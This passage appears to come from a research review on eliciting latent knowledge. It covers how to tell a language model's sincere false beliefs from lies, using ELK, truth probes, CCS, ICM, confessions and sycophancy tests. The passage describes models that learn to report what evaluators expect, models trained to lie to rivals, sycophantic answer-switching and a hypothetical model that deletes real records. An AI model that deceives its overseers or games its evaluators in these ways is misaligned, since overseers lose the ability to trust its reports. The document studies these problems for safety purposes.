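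The theorem also doesn't address belief, since it applies equally to a model that lies and one that is sincere, provided both use the same secret rule to decide when to misbehave. It doesn't explain the results for the two hostile models either, because their rule wasn't secret. They became hostile when a question was about weight, which anyone can tell by reading the question.

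## Eliciting latent knowledge when the model may be wrong

Researchers could try to train a model to report what it believes, instead of looking for signs of lying. A sincerely wrong model would then state its false belief, and someone might notice the error. This is difficult because people can only reward answers that they can check, and a model may learn to tell them whatever they would have concluded anyway. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem, usually called ELK.

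### The guarded diamond

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a vault and protects a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage they would rate highly. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. In some, a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, so in this sense it knows that the diamond is gone.

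The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple scenes where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes people cannot follow.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator works out what the predictor believes and puts it in human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and reports that. The two give the same answers about simple scenes, but if a thief tampers with the camera in a way no one would notice, the direct translator reports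 that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Christiano and colleagues consider ways to favour the direct translator and look for a counterexample to each. Someone could secretly tamper with the vault and then label the footage, which penalises a reporter that imitates ordinary onlookers, because they wouldn't know about the tampering. But a reporter could instead imitate an onlooker who checks for every trick a person might think of, and it would still miss any other trick. Developers could also favour reporters that are simple or fast, because looking up a belief seems easier than simulating a person. This fails if the predictor is so large and unfamiliar that translating its beliefs takes more work than simulating a person.

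The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for solutions. One proposal in its *ELK prize results* uses two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has stolen it. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ between them. This works only if the predictor can tell the two worlds apart. If the thief has fooled the predictor too, the direct translator also gives the same answers in both.

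### When honest answers are true

Friedl and colleagues state the problem mathematically, using the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather. The AI receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine, Y, affects these measurements, but no instrument records it. The developers see the same reports as the AI, so they can check its answers about temperature but not about sunshine. Sunshine is latent for the developers, meaning they cannot observe it directly, so their reward cannot depend on it directly.

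The theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, which choose the best possible answers under every change to the environment. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. A robustly capable agent that learns of the fault stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

One theorem gives conditions under which an agent's honest answers are always true. The agent's observations, o, must settle the question, so that for every o that can occur there is one value y* with P(Y = y* | o) = 1, where P is the true probability. The agent must also be capable enough. Friedl and colleagues measure this by regret, the expected reward that an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. If its regret stays below δ under every change to the environment, its own probabilities P_A satisfy

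P_A(Y = y* | o) ≥ 1 − Cδ

where C is a constant that depends on the environment. Once Cδ is below one half, the agent considers the true value more likely than all the others combined, so its best guess is correct. If C were 20, for example, any regret below 0.025 would be low enough. Beyond this threshold, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

The theorem assumes that the agent's model of the world has the same variables as the real world and that the agent perceives its observations correctly. It also requires that the best answer depend on the state of the environment and that the agent's answer not affect the environment in ways that change the reward. Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" environments.

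These conditions rule out sincere errors but don't detect them. Neither of the honest but mistaken referees meets them, since one lacked information and the other lacked capability. A real model can excel at programming and still have a false belief about medicine, and nobody can measure its regret under every possible change. The theorem describes a level of ability at which sincere errors would disappear, but it gives developers no practical way to check that a model has reached it.

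### When training rewards a simulator

In practice, an evaluator decides which answers earn a reward. Let E be the value that the evaluator considers correct. The agent earns 1 if its answer matches E and 0 otherwise. The evaluator's mistakes are learnable if, somewhere in training, the agent's observations point to one answer as the most likely verdict and another as the most likely truth:

argmax_y P(E = y | o) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | o).

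Here argmax_y is the value of y that gives the highest probability. Friedl and colleagues prove that if such mistakes occur in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Such an agent becomes an evaluation simulator, a general version of the human simulator, and gives the evaluator's likely verdict even when it believes something else.

Suppose an evaluator calls every warm day sunny. On a warm but cloudy day, the agent might be 90% sure that it is cloudy and 95% sure that the evaluator will say it is sunny. Answering "sunny" then earns an average reward of 0.95, and answering "cloudy" only 0.05. If the evaluator instead made mistakes at random on 10% of days, the honest answer, "cloudy", would still earn a higher average reward, 0.82 compared with 0.18 for "sunny".

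Even rare mistakes in human labels can matter if the reporter can learn to reproduce them. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if a reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn honesty, developers can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, provided that training would otherwise favour the honest reporter. They suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident it is wrong, and having an AI critic point out how a human label might be mistaken.

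Perfect training labels would not solve the problem either if the evaluator would be wrong under some other conditions. During training, an agent that aims for the truth and one that aims to match the evaluator (an evaluation simulator) give the same answers, so they receive the same reward. For example, if engineers label only code that they fully understand, a model could learn to recognise either correct code or code that the engineers would consider correct. The difference would appear only when a bug was too subtle for them to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove in an impossibility theorem that a training method may then produce the evaluation simulator if it is indifferent between agents that are equally capable in training.

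The theorem shows that this may happen, but not how likely it is. It also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods tend to favour some solutions, often simpler ones, over others that score equally well, although nobody has shown that this reliably favours honesty. Methods that use a model's internals as well as its behaviour might also avoid the result. The proofs concern agents that misreport accurate beliefs, so they don't describe how a model could come to be sincerely wrong.

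### Who is wrong

Even a complete solution to ELK would not identify false beliefs as false. Christiano and colleagues count a solution as successful if the model never gives an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. If a thief swaps the diamond for a replica good enough to fool the predictor, a direct translator will meet this standard by saying that the diamond is safe. Its answer reveals what the predictor believes, but it would give the same answer if the belief were true.

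How much an honest report reveals depends on who is mistaken. The table shows what each kind of reporter says about a yes/no question.

| Who is wrong | Honest reporter | Simulator of the overseers | What honesty exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overseers | States the truth | Repeats the overseers' error | A disagreement |
| The model and the overseers | States the shared error | States the shared error | Nothing |
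| Only the model | States the model's error | States the truth | A disagreement |

When only the model is wrong, a simulator hides the model's error by giving the right answer. Take the model that deletes a company's records because it believes the company is made up. If its overseers ask whether the records are real, a simulator will say yes, because the overseers think so, and the model will continue to delete them. An honest reporter will say that the records are fictional, which gives the overseers a chance to stop the model.

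When the model is wrong and the overseers are right, accurate labels can push training towards the simulator, because they mark an honest report as incorrect and a simulated human answer as correct. Christiano and colleagues mention a version of this in which a person tampers with the vault so cleverly that the AI is fooled too, and the direct translator loses reward for an honest mistake. The pressure would be weaker if training also corrected the model's underlying belief, but training that rewards only the reporter's answers does not necessarily do that.

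A disagreement between a model and its overseers does not show which side is wrong. Suppose the model is wrong on 20 of 100 yes/no questions and the overseers are wrong on 10. If their errors are unrelated, they will share about 2, and honest reporting will produce 26 disagreements, with the model wrong in 18 and the overseers wrong in 8. But models learn largely from human writing, so they probably share more errors than this. If they share 8, there are only 14 disagreements, and 8 of the model's 20 false beliefs go unnoticed. On questions the overseers cannot answer, which are the ones ELK is meant for, no disagreement can arise, and a false answer may look like useful new information.

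Using several reporters doesn't help much with sincere errors. Christiano and colleagues suggest training a variety of reporters and treating an action as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. This is a sensible precaution against human simulators, since one honest reporter is enough to flag the tampering. But if the predictor mistakenly believes that the diamond is safe, every honest reporter will report that it is safe.

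Honest answers can also leave the overseers' own errors in place. In another example, Christiano and colleagues imagine overseers who think flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten people fall ill after a party and the overseers ask whether miasma was present, the intended answer is roughly yes, because something real caused the pattern they use "miasma" to explain. If someone had poisoned the guests, the answer should be no. Neither answer requires the AI to explain viruses, so the overseers could get reasonable answers for years and keep their mistaken theory.

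### Knowledge that a model does not state

ELK is worth solving only if models hold knowledge that their answers leave out. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that very likely held such knowledge. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, separately on 12 sets of questions. The resulting 96 models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" did. When checking addition, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. In geography, he places a city in the Northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

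Mallen and colleagues fitted linear probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. This imitates the situation of an overseer who has reliable labels only for easy questions and cannot trust the model on hard ones. They measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour a probe recovered:

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best probe averaged 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap. When the test questions were not harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%. Probes on the middle layers were the most reliable, while those on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers.

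Although these models are old and small, the experiment is good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. It is less informative about sincere error, because the researchers had also trained every model on correct answers. One set of questions, about whether a given person wrote a given book, suggests what happens when a model lacks the knowledge. Even the ceiling probe reached only 0.64 on the hard questions, which are about obscure books, probably because the models did not know most of the answers.

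Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector, which learns what is normal from Alice's easy questions and flags anything unusual. It needs no examples of bad behaviour, and its best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. But it would probably not flag a sincere false belief, because it relies on the model processing Bob's questions differently from Alice's, and a model that is sincerely wrong may process a question in its usual way.

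In a 2026 experiment, researchers looked for unstated knowledge in a model that had not been trained to make mistakes. They gave the model, Qwen 2.5 32B, passages from blogs and told it to argue for the most compelling conclusion about the blogger's gender. It chose the wrong gender for 29% of 400 posts. They then sampled 16 answers per post and kept 34 that argued for the wrong gender and that an AI judge found persuasive. In 74% of these cases, a linear probe recovered the true gender from the model's activations before it began to reason.

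That is about 25 of 34 cases, a small enough sample that the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 85%. The probe also learned from the authors' real genders rather than the model's stated beliefs, so it may have picked up clues that the model encoded but never drew a conclusion from. The other nine or so cases are closer to sincere error, because neither the argument nor the probe was right. In those cases, the model may have believed its conclusion, or the probe may have failed.

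The same researchers tested whether training a model on its own false arguments would make it dishonest elsewhere, and found that it mostly did not. On questions about censorship in China, training on false conclusions changed the model's answers in much the same way as training on true ones. Training on false arguments that the model probably knew were wrong, judging by the probe, had a slightly larger effect on those questions but none on MASK. One explanation is that the model learned a faulty way of guessing gender without learning to deceive. If so, a model trained on bad labels can make errors without recognising them.

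### Attempts to train honest reporters

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. After its main answer, the model writes a confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model keeps any reward it gained by misbehaving, even if it confesses.

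Removing the penalty for confessing gives a model less reason to lie, but someone still has to judge whether the confession is honest. If the judge can be fooled, the model may learn to write confessions that merely seem honest, as the impossibility theorem implies. Even an honest confession won't reveal a mistake the model doesn't know it made. A model that misunderstood an instruction but believes it complied will honestly report that all went well.

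*Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to deal with simulators directly. It trains a second, honest persona within the model to reveal what the main persona leaves out. If a reviewer who saw only the model's responses could have written the training data, the persona could do well just by simulating that reviewer. To avoid this, the method uses an outside model that is given both a biased and an unbiased system prompt and told which one led to each response. This resembles the plan in which a person tampers with the vault and then labels the footage, and it may have the same weakness, since the persona could learn to simulate a better-informed reviewer. The extra information is about what influenced a response, so it may help reveal a hidden bias, but it does not show whether the model's beliefs about the world are true.

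A third approach is to tell the model how flawed its evaluators are. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) attaches a description of the evaluator to each training example, then asks the trained model for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s was the evaluator's suggestibility. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt described its level. The researchers then told the trained model that the evaluator was not suggestible at all, a level it had never encountered in training.

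The model then agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions. Shuffling the descriptions removed the benefit, so the model was using their content. But the results were unstable, and three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree. The test is also easier than it sounds, because the honest answer already earned more than agreement whenever s was below 1. The model had therefore practised being honest with the stricter evaluators and only had to continue the pattern. Harris and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. It uses sums that the model can presumably do, whereas a model that sincerely believed that 8 plus 5 is 14 would confirm that answer even to an ideal evaluator.

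## Probes that look for truth inside a model

Training a model to report its beliefs can go wrong because evaluators reward what the model writes. A truth probe uses the model's activations, so it doesn't need a report. But many other properties correlate with truth, and the probe may detect one of those instead.

### Fitting a probe to labelled statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained supervised truth probes on Llama 2 models, using statements labelled true or false. They chose simple statements on narrow topics, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", because the models had very likely learned the relevant facts.

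They first looked for where a model represents whether a statement is true. They asked a model whether the statement that Chicago is in Canada was true, and recorded its activations. They then replaced these, one position and layer at a time, with activations from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. Replacing activations at the end of the statement, including those on the full stop, made the answer "TRUE" more likely, so the probes read the activations on the full stop.

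Marks and Tegmark compared two ways of fitting the probe, the difference-in-means method and logistic regression, which adjusts the coefficients until the probe predicts the labels as well as possible. Logistic regression can produce a direction that separates the examples well but is tilted away from the model's own truth direction, because it also corrects for other features that overlap with truth.

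On the larger models, both kinds of probe worked well on topics they had not been trained on. Probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, so they probably had not just learned something about numbers.

Adding the probe's direction to a model's activations also changed its answers. Suppose a model's probability of "TRUE" minus its probability of "FALSE" averages −0.6 on false statements and 0.6 on true ones. If adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.42, it closes 85% of the gap (1.02 of 1.2). In the 13-billion-weight model, the direction from a difference-in-means probe closed 85% of the gap. The direction from a logistic regression probe fitted to the same statements closed only 33%, although the two kinds of probe classified these test statements about equally well.

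A probe might also respond to how plausible a text is. To test this, Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to text that was neither true nor false and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on some sets of negated statements, where likely text tends to be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, a model gives "France" the highest probability of any country. The truth probes must therefore have responded to more than plausibility. The plausibility direction also changed the model's answers, covering 70% of the gap on the 13-billion-weight model, so a direction can affect which statements a model labels true without being a good measure of truth.

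Negation has reduced the accuracy of other truth probes. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe their earlier tests of probes that another team had fitted to statements without negations. On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", even after the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned a feature that matched truth only in the original data.

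When a truth probe fails on negated statements, the cause may lie partly in the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, fitted probes to affirmative statements on six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. Any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, counted as success, but the trend still suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. The probes did little better than chance on a model with random weights, so their success on trained models depended on what those models had learned.

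### Contrast-consistent search

Supervised probes need correct labels, which nobody has for questions people cannot answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which replaces the labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

CCS turns each yes/no question into a pair of texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". Researchers record the model's activations for each text. From the activations for each "Yes" text, they subtract the average over all the "Yes" texts, and they do the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the easiest difference for a probe to find would be whether the text ended in "Yes" or "No".

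The probe turns each text's activations into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true. Call these numbers p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. A pair of 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and a contradictory pair of 0.9 and 0.8 has a loss of 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13.

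The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because swapping every p⁺ with its p⁻ leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. They suggested that conjunctions could identify the true end without labels, since a conjunction of a true statement and a false one is false and should fall at the false end.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one answer, and 83.7% for a supervised probe. In another test, putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80%. It looks as if the model still knew some of the answers it got wrong, but correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual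 prompt may just have confused it.

A simpler method is almost as accurate as CCS. It subtracts the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations for each question and finds the direction in which these differences vary most, called the first principal component. Questions on one side of the midpoint count as "Yes" and those on the other side as "No". This method was 70.1% accurate without any rule about consistency, so most of CCS's accuracy probably comes from the contrast between paired texts.

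### Coherent false beliefs

A false belief can satisfy the CCS loss just as well as a true one. Suppose one model has accurate beliefs about bats, while another sincerely believes they are egg-laying birds. The table shows what a probe would output if it read each model's beliefs perfectly.

| Question | Accurate model: p⁺, p⁻ | Loss | Mistaken model: p⁺, p⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are bats birds? | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
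| Do bats lay eggs? | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Are bats mammals? | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Both models reach a loss of exactly zero. Real probes only get close, because their outputs never quite reach 0 or 1. Checking for consistency between questions wouldn't help either, since an animal can consistently be described as a bird, as laying eggs, and as not being a mammal.

Choosing the direction of the scale by accuracy could even hide the error. If researchers tested only these three questions, the mistaken model's probe would get them all wrong, so they would reverse it and get a perfect score. In a larger test where most of the model's beliefs were correct, they would keep the right direction, but the wrong answers on the bat questions would look like mistakes by the probe.

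Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) also prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss without reading beliefs. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has more than five words, let h = 1 if the question has the property and h = 0 if not. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term becomes (h − h)², which is 0, and the second is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. In this example, the probe has the lowest possible loss but only detects whether the question has more than five words.

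The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute the property. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which probes were supposed to detect whether a film review was positive. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, the accuracy of CCS and the principal-component method on the reviews fell to about 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

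Real data rarely contains anything so strange, but it often contains opinions. In a second experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then attributed a randomly chosen opinion to her. The probes detected Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the word for her opinion matched the answer that followed.

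A third experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The prompt explained that she gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and the probe then had to classify a new text. The CCS probes were all fitted to the same data and differed only in their random starting values, but almost half of them predicted the answer Alice would give about companies. The principal-component method mostly gave the right answer.

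Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem as CCS. A model that predicts human writing benefits from representing what different people and political groups believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. Adding consistency rules would exclude properties such as the number of words in a question, but probably not the worldview of someone the model can imitate.

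### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) uses a model's predictions instead of its activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, designed it to label a set of examples without human help, so that a model could then train on the labels. It looks for a set of labels D with a high score

U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

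Here P is the probability that the model gives to the label yᵢ of example xᵢ after seeing the other labelled examples, I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards labels that predict one another. The second prevents trivial solutions such as labelling everything "true", because two different answers to the same sum cannot both be correct.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and improves them step by step. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To help it recover from poor early choices, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, but less often as the search goes on.

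On common misconceptions and school maths problems, training on ICM's labels worked as well as training on correct ones. ICM also reached 80% accuracy at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for people. It failed when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mention the sun, because coherence can't reveal a preference the model has no reason to guess.

A sincere false belief creates the opposite problem, because the model is likely to predict it. Suppose the mistaken model gives each of its three false labels about bats a probability of 0.9 when shown the other two, but would give each correct label only 0.3 when shown the other two correct ones. With natural logarithms, the false set scores 3 × log 0.9 = −0.32 and the correct set scores 3 × log 0.3 = −3.61. Neither set contains a contradiction, so ICM selects the false one, and training on it would reinforce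 the error.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a general explanation of why such methods work, including ICM and several others. They make a model's behaviour as a whole more probable under the model as it was before this training. The paper proves that this succeeds when the earlier model closely approximates the process that produced the data. If the earlier model is confidently wrong, coherence gives no reason to expect a correction.

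### Three harder tests

Most tests of these methods use data in which truth is the most noticeable difference between examples, true and false cases are equally common, and every question has an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They tested Llama 3.1 models with CCS, the principal-component method and several ways of prompting. ICM takes a lot of compute, so they used a similar method that takes less and repeatedly relabels examples using its previous answers. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that this method's labels were about as accurate as ICM's. Canavan and colleagues also tested an "easy-to-hard" probe, fitted to labelled comparisons of numbers in the hope that it would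 work on harder questions.

To make another feature more noticeable than truth, one study used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems and altered one solution in each pair at random. When the prompt said that a character agreed with the altered solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

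The results were similar for naturally occurring features. The researchers used political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning, and asked for one or the other in the prompt. Even when they asked about accuracy, every method except combinations of many principal components matched the political leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. An auditor who applied such a probe to political claims might mistake a measure of the claims' political leaning for a measure of what the model believes.

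Unbalanced training data is hard to avoid when the behaviour to detect is rare. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on sets of computer command sequences that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, then measured how well the probes ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. At 99% and 100%, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use these training examples. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-weight model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-weight one. Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On maths problems, CCS and the principal-component method did at least as well when trained only on incorrect solutions as when trained on a balanced set, but much worse when trained only on correct ones.

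The last test mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. The researchers calculated the share of the total spread in scores that came from the maths. A share of 50% means a method's scores are as extreme for the politics as for the maths. Some methods ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC of more than 0.8, but the share was below 60% for every method without access to the correct labels. An extreme score is therefore weak evidence that a model has a definite belief on the question.

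Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and training a single probe with both CCS and labelled easy questions. These approaches sometimes helped, but no method handled any of the three problems reliably. The researchers made the test easier in one respect by using the right answers to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". In real use those answers would not be available, so a probe could fail without anyone noticing.

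### Truth and the expected answer

Labelled data can leave the same ambiguity, as Jayabahu (2026) shows in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. In a game, the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell the value to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time.

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only to conversations with allies, where the model answers truthfully. The secret value and the expected answer are then the same in every example (if one is 1, so is the other), so the researcher cannot tell from the data which of them the probe has learned. In conversations with a rival, the two are always opposite, so a probe that tracks the expected answer will label the true value as false and the false value as true.

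At the model's final layer, the probe fitted to conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, across three separately trained models. A probe fitted to conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000, so the truth was still easy to read. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that the model had hidden or lost it.

An AUROC of 0.006 means that the probe separates true from false almost perfectly, but in reverse. When the model talks to a rival, the expected answer is always the opposite of the truth, so the same probe has an AUROC of 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 for the expected answer. Fitting only to allies doesn't always produce this reversal. In two other trained models, which gave rivals the same value whatever the secret was, probes fitted to allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth.

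Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. In a version with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were perfect on new conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 for the truth on the same conversations with rivals.

The perfect score for mixed training should be treated with some caution, because the mixed probe had about twice as many examples and needed labelled examples of lying, which an auditor may not have. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have been detecting information copied from the prompt. In a harder version, where an instructed model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, the mixed probe scored at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. In that version, the probe seems to have detected something the model had computed.

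Adding conversations with rivals separates truth from the expected answer, but not from belief. The models were given the correct value, so what they had reason to believe always matched what was true. Separating truth from belief would require cases in which the model is sincerely wrong.

### When a representation counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a model counts as a belief. Each is a matter of degree, and they argue that no single standard is enough.

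Accuracy means that the representation is mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer. It gives researchers a place to start, just as someone learning an unknown language starts by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining. But usable test questions have settled answers, and the true answers to such questions are also the ones that are easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so accuracy alone can't show which of these properties the representation tracks.

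Coherence means that the representation respects logic and doesn't depend on wording. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe the dog is to the left of the cup. CCS relies on one part of this standard, consistency between a statement and its negation, and its failures show that many features other than truth are also coherent.

Uniformity means that one method of reading the representation works across subjects. Without it, a probe's success on statements about cities and numbers gives little reason to trust it on medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard partly for practical reasons, since a model could track truth differently in every subject, and researchers would then not know where to look for it.

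Use means that the representation affects what the model does. For example, suppose a model is choosing what to carry in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should become more likely to choose a newspaper instead of an umbrella. This is a stricter test than changing whether the model labels a statement "TRUE", because the model isn't asked whether the statement is true.

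A sincere false belief can meet these standards. The accuracy requirement applies to the representation as a whole, across many questions, so a model can be wrong about bats and still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein want researchers to establish a method on true beliefs, then extend it to systematically false ones. This order is sensible, but the extension is difficult because researchers cannot tell from data without false beliefs whether a probe tracks the model's beliefs or the facts.

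### World, belief, plausibility or common opinion

A probe that detected beliefs perfectly would output "true" for a sincere false belief. In the earlier example, the model believes the right answer to 80 of 100 yes/no questions. The probe would output "true" for every answer the model gives sincerely, including the 18 that are false.

This ideal probe is only 80% accurate when measured against the facts. A probe that was 85% accurate would look better, but it must disagree with the model's beliefs on at least five questions. Researchers who choose probes by their accuracy may therefore choose one that is worse at detecting beliefs. If they follow the recommendation in the accuracy standard and leave out the questions the model gets wrong, they may be unable to tell the two probes apart.

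We can tell what a probe tracks only by testing it on statements for which the possibilities would lead to different outputs. The table shows the output to expect under each possibility.

| Statement | The facts | The model's belief | Plausible text | Common opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | True | True | True | True |
| "Paris is not in France" | False | False | True | False |
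| A popular myth that the model rejects | False | False | Usually true | True |
| A sincere false belief that few people share | False | True | Depends on wording | False |

Much of the data used to train probes consists of statements whose truth matches their plausibility, so these statements cannot show which property a probe has found. Negated statements separate the two, and Marks and Tegmark's results on them are good evidence that their probes found more than plausibility. Marks and Tegmark could not rule out that the probes had found what is commonly believed rather than what is true, because they used only uncontroversial statements.

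Popular myths are a better test of whether a probe tracks common opinion. Farquhar and colleagues tried unsupervised probes on questions designed around misconceptions. Accuracy was poor with a plain question but improved when the prompt asked for a literal reading, whether or not it also described a careful professor. The model's knowledge presumably stayed the same across prompts, so at least some of these probes were detecting something other than that knowledge.

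Only the last kind of statement separates the model's belief from the facts. To use it, researchers need evidence of the belief from a source other than the probe, such as the model's choices in tasks that depend on that belief. Models with implanted false facts are useful because researchers know in advance which belief to look for.

If a probe outputs "false" for a statement that the model asserts and acts on, the model may secretly believe the statement is false. But a probe trained on correct labels may instead be using clues that the model never put together, as the probe for bloggers' gender may have done. The probe would then have found a real error without detecting what the model believes. Changing the activations along the probe's direction could help distinguish these explanations, since this should affect the model's choices if the direction represents its belief, but not if it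 only captures unused clues.

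## Sycophancy: changed answers and changed beliefs

Sycophancy means fitting answers to a user's stated views or wishes. For example, a model may correctly answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then switch to Sydney when the user objects. The model may still believe the answer is Canberra, in which case it is lying and a lie detector might catch it. The objection may instead have changed its belief, so that it treats Sydney as the capital for the rest of the conversation. That belief is false but sincere, although it may not last beyond the conversation. Or the model may have had no firm belief and could have given either answer from the start.

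The table shows what each explanation predicts when a model has given in to a user's wrong answer.

| | Insincere agreement | Shifted belief | No firm belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, no cue from the user | Right every time | Right every time | Answers vary |
| User suggests the right answer instead | Still right | Still right | Right more often than with no cue |
| Truth probe after the wrong cue | Favours the right answer | Favours the user's answer | No clear preference |
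| Later turns | Uses the right answer when there is nobody to please | Keeps using the user's answer until new evidence appears | Changes again easily |

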